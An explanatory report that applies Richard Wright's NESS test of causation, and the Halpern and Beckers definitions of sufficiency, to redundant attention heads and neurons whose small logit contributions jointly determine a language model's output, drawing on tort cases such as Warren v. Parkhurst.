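# The NESS test of causation applied to redundant neural network components

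## Why removing one component at a time finds no cause

Richard Wright developed the NESS test of causation in tort law, the branch of law under which people pay for harm they have caused. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set", and a condition counts as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it. Lawyers already had a simpler test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the condition, but it fails when a harm had more causes than it needed. Neural networks can present the same problem on a far larger scale. When a language model produces a word, hundreds of its internal parts may each have made that word slightly more likely, and removing any one of them changes nothing a user would see.

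### How the parts add up

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting it outputs the token with the highest score. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are built mainly from attention heads and neurons. A head moves information from one position in the text to another. A neuron is a unit that activates in response to a pattern in its input. Researchers also train a second network to find *features*, which are patterns of activity spread over many neurons. A *component* is any one head, neuron or learned feature, treated as a candidate cause.

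In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described a transformer as keeping a running total, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. The attention heads within a layer add their outputs in parallel. At the end, the model rescales the total (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, 2026).

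So, apart from the rescaling, a logit is a sum of the components' contributions, and anyone with access to the model's internals can look up each term. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) did this in *Summing Up The Facts* for prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads raised the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, including Italy and Rome. Others raised the scores of countries in general, regardless of which was correct. Italy scored highest because both groups raised its score, and most of the mechanisms could not have produced the right answer alone.

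The *margin* is the logit of the token the model chose minus the logit of its rival, and the output occurs when the margin is above zero. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses the same quantity for a riddle about *The Lion King*, where the right answer is "Scar" and the tempting wrong one is "Simba". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it over probabilities because a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whereas the same contribution might change a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. The margin covers only two tokens, so a third could in principle overtake both.

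### Taking a component out

To find out what a component did, a researcher removes it and measures the margin again. Later computations still need a number from that component, so the researcher overwrites its output with a *replacement value*. Ablation uses zero or the component's average output over many prompts. Activation patching uses its output on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda describe running the model on "The Louvre is in" and saving the activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation in place of the original. The researcher checks how far the scores have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeats the procedure for the next component.

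The measured effect of removing a component depends on the value that replaces its activation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that using an average or a value from another prompt removes only the information that varies between prompts. Yavuz picked 12 neurons in a small model that was answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the margin by 27%. Giving them the values they had on other capital questions barely changed it, because those neurons had nearly the same activation on every question. Both measurements are right, but the first removes the neurons' whole activation while the second removes only the part that varies between questions.

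The *gain* of a component is what it adds to the margin at its actual value, compared with its replacement value. If a head's output adds 0.05 to the margin on this prompt and its average output would add 0.03, its gain is 0.02 against the average and 0.05 against zero. Now suppose every component starts at its replacement value. Normally the rival token leads in that state, and the components have a deficit to make up. The *threshold T* is the size of that deficit, the total gain that must be exceeded for the output to occur. If *S* is the set of components at their actual values, and all the rest sit at their replacement values, then

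$$\text{margin}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} g_i - T$$

where $g_i$ is the gain of component $i$. A set of components suffices for the output when its total gain exceeds *T*.

The formula is a simplification because it treats gains as fixed numbers that add. In practice, the final rescaling depends on the whole total, and later components take earlier ones as input, so removing one can alter another. Still, the sum is a reasonable first model. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons and compared each subset's effect with the sum of its neurons' separate effects. On the capital questions, the two agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99 (1 is a perfect fit). On two-step riddles like the Lion King one, R² was between 0.84 and 0.90 across three models, and the subsets' effects on the margin were roughly a fifth smaller than the sums.

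### Three hundred small pushes

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" rather than its rival, "Paris". Three hundred components each have a gain of 0.02, and *T* is 2.01. (The numbers are invented, and no trained network is this uniform.) The total gain is 6.00, so the margin is 3.99. Removing any one component lowers the total to 5.98 and the margin to 3.97, so the model still chooses "Rome".

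The standard test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law is the *but-for test*, under which a condition is a cause only if the result would not have occurred without it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the question is whether the victim would have been harmed as she was but for the defendant's action. The model would still have produced "Rome" without component 17, so under this test component 17 is not a cause. By the same reasoning, neither is any of the other 299 components.

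Removing 200 of them together, however, leaves 100 with a total gain of 2.00, which falls short of 2.01, so the output flips to "Paris". Removing 199 is not enough, since the remaining 101 still supply 2.02. Any block of 200 therefore passes the but-for test, although no member of it does. Nothing else in the example carries the margin past the threshold, so if none of the 300 components is a cause, the original output has no clear cause.

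Whether a component is a but-for cause also depends on how many others were active. If only 101 had been active, with the other 199 at their replacement values, removing any one of the 101 would have flipped the output, so each would have been a but-for cause. Component 17 has a gain of 0.02 in both cases. The same is true of votes in an election. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) contrasts a 6–5 vote, in which every voter on the winning side is critical, with an 11–0 vote, in which none is.

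Changing the replacement value changes the numbers but doesn't solve the problem. If each of the 300 gains is 0.05 when measured against zero, the total gain is 15.00. The actual run has not changed, so the margin is still 3.99 and *T* must be 11.01. Flipping the output now takes 80 removals instead of 200. Removing one component still leaves a margin of 3.94, so the but-for test again yields no cause.

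Experiments on trained models give roughly similar results. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied a 421-million-parameter model that picks the best of several described options. They replaced the output of each of its 448 attention heads with its average, one head at a time. No single replacement lowered accuracy by more than 2.5 points, which is one question in a sample of forty. When they removed the 80 heads that did most to make the model follow an option's name over its description, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 41.9%, while removing random sets of 80 lowered it only to 85.2%. These are rates over many questions, so they do not show that any one answer had the structure of the example, and some answers may well have depended on a single head. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports an even smaller effect for single units in a language model. Removing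 one changed next-token predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of log-probability, and the paper describes this as "redundancy, not irrelevance". That interpretation needs evidence beyond the removals, because a unit that does nothing would give the same result. A null result from one removal is therefore weak evidence either way, and *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a mathematical model of redundant codes.

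### Why not just measure the margin?

An interpretability researcher may object that the puzzle comes from using a yes-or-no measure. The margin did fall, from 3.99 to 3.97, and a precise enough measure would detect the change. Heimersheim and Nanda give similar advice, warning that all-or-nothing measures can make real contributors look unimportant because none of them crosses the threshold alone, or can give all the credit to whichever contributor happened to push the total past it.

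This is sound advice for finding contributors, but it answers a different causal question. Showing that each component is a but-for cause of the margin being exactly 3.99 does not show that it is a but-for cause of the output being "Rome". The commentary to the American Model Penal Code similarly asks whether the harm would otherwise have occurred in exactly the way it did, and each of two fires that burn down a house together probably passes that test. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in law, an effect described finely enough seems to have everything as its cause. For example, a network component with a negative gain, a *suppressor*, pushed towards "Paris", yet the margin would not have been exactly 3.99 without it. It would be strange to call it a cause of "Rome" for that reason.

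### Both needed, either enough, or many votes

Whether removing one component changes the output depends on how the total gain of the remaining components compares with the threshold *T*. If two components each have a gain of 1.5 and *T* is 2, both are needed, so removing either flips the output. If each has a gain of 2.5, either is enough, so removing one does not change the output.

The 300-component case fits neither description, since no component is needed and none is close to enough on its own. Two components cannot reproduce it, because if neither is needed, each is enough without the other, which is the either-enough case again. The smallest version has three components of equal gain, any two of which are enough.

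| Structure | Gains | T | Margin with all active | Margin with one removed | Margin with only one active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1.5, 1.5 | 2 | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Either enough | 2.5, 2.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any two of three | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Running example | 300 × 0.02 | 2.01 | 3.99 | 3.97 | −1.99 |

Heimersheim and Nanda discuss the two-component structures as AND and OR gates. Their remedy for the OR gate is to restore a single component in a damaged run, which tests whether that component is sufficient, rather than damage one in a working run, which tests whether it is necessary. Restoring either component of an OR gate brings the answer back, so the experiment finds both. The last two rows of the table show why this does not work in the many-votes case. Removing one component leaves the margin above zero and restoring one leaves it below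 zero, so one-at-a-time experiments that measure only the output find no component either way.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers call the situation in the running example *overdetermination*, meaning that more contributions are active than the result needs. It is easily confused with *preemption*, in which one cause produces the result and so stops a backup from producing it. In the standard legal examples, a house's destruction is overdetermined if two fires merge and burn it down when either would have been enough. If one fire burns the house down shortly before another reaches it, the first preempts the second. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that both patterns defeat a but-for test on single causes, since changing either candidate alone leaves the outcome unchanged.

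The correct verdicts still differ. Courts hold that each of the merging fires caused the damage and that the late fire did not. They also impose liability in the mixed cases, where any two of three factors would have sufficed, and these cases most resemble that of the 300 components. Philosophers have been less certain about overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people's judgements about them are unclear. His 1973 theory built causation out of but-for dependence, but he accepted that preemption shows there can be causation without dependence, and he added chains of intermediate events to his theory to deal with it.

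Preemption in a network requires one component's gain to change when another is removed. Suppose the threshold is 2, head A has a gain of 3, and head B contributes nothing while A is active but 2.5 once A is removed. Removing A lowers the margin from 1.0 to 0.5, so the output stays the same, even though B played no part in the original run. Researchers have found heads that behave somewhat like B. In a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name, removing a head that supplies the name leads a backup head to supply it. The gains in the running example are fixed by stipulation, whatever else one removes, so it is a case of overdetermination only. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024), Mueller warned interpretability researchers about both preemption and overdetermination.

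A better test than but-for must therefore count 300 weak contributors as causes without also counting an idle backup. NESS is an obvious candidate, since it checks whether a component belongs to a sufficient set and does not require the output to depend on that component in the actual run. But does it count each component with a gain of 0.02 as a cause, when that component is far from sufficient on its own and can be removed without changing the output?

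The main rivals to NESS are the definitions of actual cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They keep the but-for question but allow one to ask it under a *contingency*, a setting of other variables that may differ from what actually happened. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, apply this approach to the 11–0 election: each voter is a cause of the victory because, had five of the others switched sides, that voter's choice would have decided it. In the running example, if 199 other components are set to their replacement values, the output depends on component 17. NESS uses only sets of actual conditions and has no explicit provision for changing the others, so it may or may not be as permissive. Hardly any published work applies NESS directly to neural networks, and how the two approaches compare there depends mostly on the definitions, above all on what "sufficient"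 means inside a network.

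## What the NESS test says and the cases it was built for

### Where the test came from

John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the cause of an event is a whole set of conditions that together are enough to produce it. People usually pick one member of the set and call it "the cause", but Mill thought this choice had no scientific basis. He also assumed that only one such set would be present on any occasion. If that were true, every member of the set would be a but-for cause, and the puzzle of the 300 components could not arise.

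H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré dropped the assumption in their 1959 treatise *Causation in the Law*. They recognised that several sufficient sets can be present at once, and that a condition can be necessary in the weaker sense that one of those sets would be incomplete without it. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, regard this as a major advance that got little notice because most of the book dealt with which contributing conditions people single out as causes. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, observes that Hart and Honoré apparently still expected a contributing condition to be either necessary for the result or sufficient without its competitors. This excludes weak contributors, such as a component with a gain of 0.02 in the running example, which is neither.

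Philosophers know the idea mainly through John Mackie. Mackie (1965) considered a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit could not have burned the house down alone, since a fire also needs something to burn. But it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient, and that set was only one of many that could have started a fire. Mackie called such a condition an "insufficient but necessary part" of an "unnecessary but sufficient" condition, or an INUS condition.

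On Mackie's account, when the experts call the short circuit the cause of the fire, they also mean that no other sufficient condition for the fire was present. This requirement rules out overdetermination. Wright and Puppe report that Mackie accepted competing conditions as a cause together, but not individually. By that reasoning, the 300 components jointly cause "Rome", but no single component does.

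Ingeborg Puppe, a German legal scholar, worked out much the same test in 1980 without knowing Hart and Honoré's or Mackie's work. Wright named the test NESS in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and dropped Hart and Honoré's restrictions. He distinguished several senses of "necessary" in a 1988 article and replied to critics in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation* (2011).

### The exact wording

In the 2001 version, a condition contributed to a result if and only if it was "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing ..." that was sufficient for the result. "Existing" means that the conditions were actually present, and "antecedent" means that they belong to the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the result.

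The structure is easier to see in symbols. Let *A* be the set of all the conditions that were actually present, and let *c* be the candidate cause. Then *c* passes the NESS test when there is some set *S* such that

$$c \in S \subseteq A, \qquad S \text{ suffices}, \qquad S \setminus \{c\} \text{ does not suffice.}$$

The last requirement excludes irrelevant facts. Wright's example is a pink ribbon in the hair of someone who negligently started a fire. A sufficient set remains sufficient when the ribbon is added, but it would also be sufficient without the ribbon.

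Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, show that an irrelevant fact can pass this filter. Suppose *N* is everything needed for a fire in somebody's basement, and the owner is wearing a blue shirt. The compound fact "either the owner is not wearing a blue shirt, or *N*" is true, but it does not guarantee a fire by itself. Combined with the fact that the owner is wearing a blue shirt, it implies *N*, and therefore the fire. The shirt is thus a necessary member of a sufficient set. Fumerton and Kress suggest banning compound facts that contain a sufficient condition. Wright credits them with prompting his 2001 wording, but the shirt seems to satisfy that wording as well, so the ban is still needed.

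### Weak and strong necessity

"Necessary" can mean at least three things. A condition is strictly necessary if results of that kind never occur without it, as fires never occur without oxygen. It is strongly necessary if it passes the but-for test, meaning that this particular result would not have occurred without it. It is weakly necessary if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it. NESS requires only weak necessity. A dropped match can be strongly necessary for one forest fire even though lightning starts others. If lightning struck at the same moment, and either would have been enough to start the fire, the match is only weakly necessary.

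Suppose that removing *c* leaves all the other conditions unchanged. The but-for test then checks only whether the full set of actual conditions, *A*, still suffices without *c*. NESS allows *S* to be any subset of *A*, so every but-for cause passes NESS with *S* = *A*. But *c* can pass NESS without being a but-for cause when *A* also includes a sufficient set that does not contain *c*. Wright therefore treats the but-for test as a special case of NESS, reliable for showing that something was a cause but not for showing that it wasn't.

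### The merging fires and the interrupted poison

In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway*, a 1927 Wisconsin case, two large fires merged and burned down the plaintiff's house. One sufficient set contains the first fire, oxygen, fuel along the route, the absence of a downpour and a house still standing when the fire arrives. Without the first fire, the rest of that set would not be enough to burn the house, so the first fire passes the test. A second, nearly identical set contains the other fire instead, so that fire passes too. Wright calls this duplicative causation.

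If the second fire arrives after the first has destroyed the house, the second is not a cause under the NESS test. The set of conditions that includes the second fire also requires a standing house, and there is none. That set would have been complete if the first fire had never started, but the test counts only conditions that actually obtained.

The same reasoning covers a victim who drinks a fatal dose of poison but dies of a gunshot before the poison takes effect. Death by poisoning requires the poison to keep acting in a living body until it kills, and the bullet stops that process. All the conditions for death by gunshot are present, so the bullet is a cause of the death and the poison is not.

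This verdict depends on which conditions belong in the set. If "the victim swallowed a fatal dose" were enough by itself, the poison would pass the test. Wright therefore has to include the later steps of the poisoning among the required conditions, and his critics focus on this requirement.

### Twenty-six mills on one creek

The legal case most similar to the running example is *Warren v. Parkhurst*, decided in New York in 1904. Twenty-six mill owners discharged sewage and other waste into a creek upstream of the plaintiff's land, and the stench made the land useless. Each discharge was "merely nominal" and would have done no harm alone. The court held: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

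Wright's analysis supposes that some number *N* of the discharges, well above one but below twenty-six, was just enough. Any one discharge then forms a set with *N* − 1 others that is sufficient, but would not be if that discharge were removed. The mills outside the set were also discharging, so one must check that they did not prevent the set from having its effect. In *Warren* they only made the smell worse, so all twenty-six discharges pass the test.

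The same reasoning applies to components as to mills. The gains of component 17 and any 100 others add up to just over the threshold *T*, while the gains of those 100 alone fall just short. Component 17 therefore passes the NESS test, provided that a set counts as sufficient whenever its gains add up to more than *T*.

#### A small discharge beside a large one

Wright treated the mills as roughly alike, but contributors often differ. Suppose 15 units of pollution are needed to cause the harm, and there are only two polluters, one discharging 15 units and the other 11. If the larger discharge can't be divided when forming a set, the smaller one is never necessary for a set to be sufficient, because the 15 units are enough on their own.

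Wright divides the larger discharge, combining the smaller polluter's 11 units with 4 of the other polluter's 15 to make a sufficient set of 15. Without the 11, only 4 remain, which is not enough, so the smaller polluter is a cause. He also gives a version that leaves the larger discharge whole and describes it as "at least large enough" to complete the set. He denies that this is a verbal trick, since a discharge of 15 units is a discharge of at least 4.

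He reasons that ownership should make no difference to physical causation. If 26 separate mills had each discharged one unit, all would have been causes. Putting 15 of the mills under one owner and 11 under another does not change what happens in the creek.

Puppe disagrees, and the article she wrote with Wright sets out both positions. In their example, one person casts 2*N* votes and another casts *N*, when 2*N* are enough. Wright counts the smaller block as a cause by describing the larger one as "at least *N*". Puppe applies the test to the conditions as they actually were, and the larger block was 2*N* votes, which was enough by itself. She allows "at least" in the general law, so that a contribution can exceed the required amount. She also accepts that several contributions can meet the requirement together when none could do so alone. But she does not count a contribution as a cause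 if it was too small by itself and another was big enough by itself.

Wright seems to have the better argument about sewage, because the units are physically separable and nobody can say which ones did the damage. But allowing contributions to be divided weakens the necessity requirement. If we may count any portion of the other contributions, we can usually leave a gap just big enough for the candidate to fill. Almost anything that contributed toward the outcome then counts as necessary for some set, and the requirement excludes little except things that made no contribution.

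Wright accepts this result. The rule he drafted for the Restatement in 2001 would count as a cause any causally relevant part of the completed process, "no matter how minimal". He would deal with trivial contributions through limits on liability, which he treats separately from causation. He later went further and proposed applying the necessity requirement only when working out the general law. Any actual condition that helped to satisfy the law would then be a cause, even if the law's requirements were satisfied several times over. Puppe still applies the necessity requirement to the actual conditions. In a network, they would disagree about whether a neuron with a tiny gain is a cause when one attention head has enough gain to exceed the threshold alone.

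### How courts treat many small contributors

Wright made this simplification because courts often don't know how large each contribution was. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (Minnesota, 1920), the plaintiff had to prove only that the defendant's fire was a "material or substantial factor", not that it was sufficient, although lawyers often cite the case as an example of two sufficient fires. Wright and Puppe object that such phrases merely label a conclusion the court has already reached.

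The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is an influential summary of American tort law. Section 27, "Multiple Sufficient Causes", in the volume published in 2010, applies when several acts occur and each would have been a but-for cause of the harm "at the same time" without the others. Each act then counts as a factual cause. This rule fits the merging fires but not the mills, since one mill alone would have caused no harm.

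A comment on section 27 of the Restatement fills the gap by considering sets of causes. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, by Lando and Schweizer, describes the any-two-of-three case the comment addresses, in which three people push a car over a cliff when two would have been enough, so no single push is necessary or sufficient. The paper reports that the Restatement applies the NESS test to such cases. Wright and Puppe welcome the comments but criticise the section, which they think would count preempted conditions as causes. The comments limit the section to duplicative cases but give no way to identify them.

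The UK Supreme Court used a larger version in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), a dispute over whether insurers had to pay businesses that lost income during the COVID-19 pandemic. In its example, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. Nobody's participation was necessary or sufficient, but the court thought it appropriate to describe each person's involvement as a cause, because it would be absurd to conclude that nobody's actions destroyed the bus. The insurers had argued that they didn't have to pay because the government would have imposed the same restrictions without the few cases of illness near any particular business. The court rejected this argument, though it was interpreting insurance policies and not setting out a general theory of causation.

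American federal courts have been less consistent. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), the defendant was one of many people who possessed images of a child's sexual abuse. According to Wright and Puppe, the Supreme Court treated each offender's possession as a cause of the victim's losses while describing tests other than but-for as "a kind of legal fiction". In *Burrage v. United States*, decided the same year, the Court insisted on but-for causation. An appeals court accepted NESS in *June v. Union Carbide* (2009) but found that the plaintiffs had not satisfied it. Wright and Puppe say that courts which know and properly understand the test generally accept it or at least rely on it, but that few courts have heard of it. The case law is therefore decent evidence that judges regard small contributors as causes, but much weaker evidence that they reach this view by looking for sufficient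 sets.

German criminal lawyers use another test, which removes conditions in groups. If several conditions can each be removed without changing the result, but cannot all be removed together, each is a cause. In the running example, this makes every component in the block of 200 a cause. It also wrongly counts an idle component with a gain of zero, because removing that component along with the block still flips the output. Requiring the smallest possible group would exclude the idle component but not the interrupted poison, because removing the poison or the bullet alone changes nothing, while removing both saves the victim. NESS gets the poison case right only because it requires that the sufficient set was actually complete.

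### Is "sufficient" too weak, or circular?

Fumerton and Kress argue that Wright has no satisfactory meaning for "sufficient". On one reading, which they call lawful sufficiency, a set of facts suffices for a result if the facts and the laws of nature together entail it. This reading lets the poison count as a cause again, even when something else killed the victim first. If someone has swallowed a fatal dose with no antidote, it follows that they will be dead by some later time, because either the poison kills them or something else kills them first. This follows without assuming that the process by which the poison kills ran to completion.

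They develop the point with a case Wright discussed in 1985. A collapsed bridge blocked a river and delayed a ship. A second bridge farther up had also collapsed and would have stopped the ship if it had got that far. Wright held that only the first collapse caused the delay, because the ship never reached the second bridge. But the second bridge was down, the ship was below it, and there was no other route. These actual facts entail that the ship would not reach its port on time. This set of facts omits the first collapse, and the second collapse is necessary for its sufficiency, so the second collapse passes the test.

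Lawful sufficiency also doesn't depend on the direction of causation. The length of a flagpole's shadow and the angle of the sun together entail the flagpole's height, but the shadow doesn't cause the pole to be that tall.

Wright can avoid all these results by requiring the set to be *causally* sufficient. Fumerton and Kress reply that this is close to defining causation in terms of itself. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) reports that Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal models, claims that these models can make the intuition behind NESS precise and that existing logical notions of necessity and sufficiency cannot.

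Wright replied in 2001 that he had always meant causal sufficiency, which has two requirements. First, a causal law has a direction, so the conditions in its "if" part are relevant to the occurrence of the "then" part and not the other way round, which rules out the flagpole example. Second, every condition in the law must have been present on the occasion in question. Wright (1987), in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility*, had already described an instance of causation as the complete realisation of an abstract law in particular facts. A law about how fallen bridges delay ships would include the ship's arrival at the bridge, and this ship never reached the second bridge. The facts about the second bridge therefore support a prediction that the ship will be late without describing a process that made it late.

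This partly escapes the circle. Mill's laws are general, and people learn them by observation and experiment, for example by changing one condition while holding the others constant. A toxicologist can establish how a poison kills without knowing what killed a particular victim, and Wright can then use the general law to explain that death without circularity. The direction of the laws is harder to account for. Fumerton and Kress point out that anyone who wants to define causation in terms of regularities must pick out the causal regularities without already using the idea of cause, and they think no philosopher has managed it.

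The legal philosopher Michael Moore goes further and holds that people recognise causation case by case, without relying on laws. Wright (2014), in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility*, objects that this leaves too much to intuition, mostly Moore's own. Neither side has settled what causation ultimately is. So in practice, the NESS test works for someone who already knows the relevant laws and their direction, but it is doubtful as a definition of causation for someone who does not.

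### What is easier in a network

An interpretability researcher with access to a model's weights is in the first position. The laws are the equations the model computes, and they run in a known direction, from earlier layers to later ones and finally to the logits. The computation does not run from the logits back to a head's output, even though one might be able to infer that output from the logits, as one infers the pole's height from its shadow.

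*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* defends a similar starting point for the Halpern–Pearl definitions. They begin from structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on others and work like assignment statements in a computer program. Halpern argues that this is not circular, even though the equations already contain causal information, because they describe what would happen if someone intervened on a variable, not what caused a particular event. People can disagree about which equations are right for a forest fire, but there is little to dispute for a trained network at the level of components. The network's equations are the program that produced the output, and a researcher can rerun it with some of the values changed.

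Courts usually work with what Wright calls causal generalisations, incomplete laws such as "a blow to the nose often makes it bleed", so they have to infer that the unlisted conditions were present. A researcher studying a network has the complete law in its equations and can record every intermediate value, and so does not have to guess whether a process ran to completion.

Several of Fumerton and Kress's other difficulties are also less serious for neural networks. They argue that NESS cannot handle chance, giving the example of a bomb triggered by radioactive decay, where no set of prior conditions guarantees the explosion. A model that always outputs its highest-scoring token involves no such chance. They also worry that the test yields endlessly many causes. For example, a train collision that a signalman failed to prevent would also not have happened if Bill Gates had been supervising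 him, so Gates's absence counts as a cause. A researcher who tests 300 components has only 300 candidate causes. And the blue-shirt trick cannot be used if sets may include only facts of the form "this component had its actual value".

Leaving something out of a set is harder with a network than with a legal case. When a lawyer leaves out the second fire, everyone understands roughly what the remaining conditions are and what they would do. But computing a network's output requires a value for every component, including those outside the set. To claim that component 17 and 100 others suffice for "Rome", a researcher has to decide whether the remaining 199 are set to their replacement values, keep their actual values, or may take any values.

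## What counts as sufficient inside a network

A definition of "sufficient" must include a rule for the components outside the set. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, complained that the NESS test looks formal but never defines sufficiency, and proposed a definition. Beckers later proposed a different one.

Sufficiency can be defined in three main ways. Under the *fixed-value rule*, every component outside the set takes its replacement value, as in the running example. Under Halpern's *strong sufficiency*, the set must also stay sufficient when any of the outside components return to their actual values. Under Beckers's *any-value rule*, the set must be sufficient whatever values the outside components take. The rules get stricter in that order, so fewer sets suffice, but not necessarily fewer components count as causes, because if only the whole network suffices,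 every component is necessary.

Researchers who explain a prediction by pointing to parts of the input, such as words or pixels, face much the same choice. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort earlier methods by how they treat the rest of the input. "Baseline" methods set it to fixed values. "Robust" methods require the prediction to stay the same for every value within some range, and "probabilistic" methods require it to stay the same with at least a stated probability when the values are drawn at random. None of these categories corresponds to strong sufficiency.

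Neither Halpern nor Beckers wrote about neural networks. This report uses arithmetic to work out what their definitions imply for the threshold model, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

### Everything else at a fixed value

The fixed-value rule gives no trouble in the running example, where every gain is positive. A single suppressor is enough to change that.

If three components have gains of 5, 1 and −3, and *T* is 2.5, the total gain is 3. The margin is therefore 0.5, and the output occurs.

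| Components at their actual values | Total gain | Margin | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | −2.5 | no |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | −1.5 | no |
| −3 | −3 | −5.5 | no |
| 5 and 1 | 6 | 3.5 | yes |
| 5 and −3 | 2 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 and −3 | −2 | −4.5 | no |
| all three | 3 | 0.5 | yes |

The component with a gain of 1 is a but-for cause, since the margin falls to −0.5 without it. But the component with a gain of 5 is sufficient alone, so {5} is the only *minimal sufficient set*, meaning a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it. If a cause is defined as a member of a minimal sufficient set, the component with a gain of 1 did not cause the output, even though the output would not have occurred without it.

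Wright's wording gives the opposite result, because it requires only that removing the candidate make some sufficient set insufficient. The full set {5, 1, −3} is sufficient and {5, −3} is not, so the 1 passes. The −3 can't pass, because adding it to a set only lowers the total.

The two wordings are easy to confuse. In his informal summary of NESS, Halpern treats "the set is not sufficient without A" as if it meant that no subset lacking A is sufficient. The two differ here because {5, −3} is not sufficient, but its subset {5} is.

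The two wordings agree whenever sufficiency is *monotonic*, which means that adding members to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. Suppose a set is sufficient with *c* but not without it. We can remove members until we reach a minimal sufficient set, one with no smaller sufficient set inside it. If this minimal set lacked *c*, it would lie inside the original set minus *c*, which would then be sufficient by monotonicity, contradicting the assumption. So the minimal set contains *c*. Suppressors break this argument because adding one can make a sufficient set insufficient.

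The same distinction appears in research on *circuits*, which are sets of components that researchers believe produce some behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) calls a circuit quasi-minimal if it has at least one member whose removal breaks it, and subset-minimal if it contains no smaller working circuit. In these terms, Wright's wording requires that removing *c* would break some quasi-minimal circuit, while the stricter wording requires that *c* belong to a subset-minimal one.

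Hadad and colleagues also show that a circuit can contain a smaller working circuit even when every member is necessary. In their toy network, the output is 1 when an odd number of components output 1. One component outputs the right answer, and two others output the same irrelevant input. The three together give the right answer because the two irrelevant outputs cancel. Removing either irrelevant component breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves the first component, which is right by itself. This cannot happen when components contribute fixed gains that add, because if removing any single member breaks a set, then every member's gain is positive and every smaller set has a smaller total.

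Wright's wording seems the better choice under the fixed-value rule. He meant NESS to catch causes that the but-for test misses, so a version that loses some but-for causes defeats that purpose. His wording is awkward, though, because the 1 passes the test only because of a sufficient set that includes the −3, even though the −3 worked against the output.

### Halpern's causal NESS test

Halpern discusses the problem using the case of the interrupted poison, where Wright requires that the victim be alive when the poison takes effect. Halpern objects that "someone poisoned the tea" and "she drank it" seem just as sufficient for her death without that condition, because she dies either way. If the condition belongs in the set, he asks why the set shouldn't also include that she wasn't immune to the poison or that nobody gave her an antidote, and he sees no obvious place to stop adding conditions.

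His solution is to define sufficiency with structural equations. A *context* is a setting of the background variables, the ones whose values the model takes as given. A set of events is sufficient if forcing those events to happen produces the result in every context. It is strongly sufficient if it remains sufficient when one adds any further facts that were true in the actual case. In symbols, with *A* as the set of all actual facts,

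$$S \text{ is strongly sufficient} \iff S \cup S' \text{ is sufficient for every } S' \subseteq A.$$

A candidate is then a cause under Halpern's "causal NESS test" if some set *S* containing it meets four conditions:

- NT1: every event in *S* actually happened.
- NT2: *S* is strongly sufficient for the result.
- NT3: *S* without the candidate is not strongly sufficient.
- NT4: the candidate is minimal, so no smaller part of it meets NT1 to NT3.

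NT4 matters only for candidate causes made of several events. Halpern proves that a cause under this test is always a single event, so someone testing one component at a time can ignore NT4.

Halpern handles the poison by adding a variable for whether the victim was alive until the poison had time to work and then died. Its actual value is "no" because the gunshot killed her first. If we hold that value fixed in a context where nobody fires a gun, she drinks the poison but stays alive. The poisoning is therefore sufficient for her death but not strongly sufficient. This works only if the model includes the extra variable, as Halpern says. In a network, any intermediate value can serve as such a variable.

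#### The suppressor example again

Strong sufficiency also fixes the problem in the example with gains of 5, 1 and −3. If the replacement values stand for the context for now, {5} is not strongly sufficient, because adding the −3 lowers the total to 2, which is below the threshold of 2.5. {5, 1} is strongly sufficient, because adding the −3 lowers its total from 6 to 3, which is still above the threshold. {5, 1} is the only minimal strongly sufficient set, so the 5 and the 1 are causes and the −3 is not. The two wordings of NESS now agree, because strong sufficiency is monotonic by definition.

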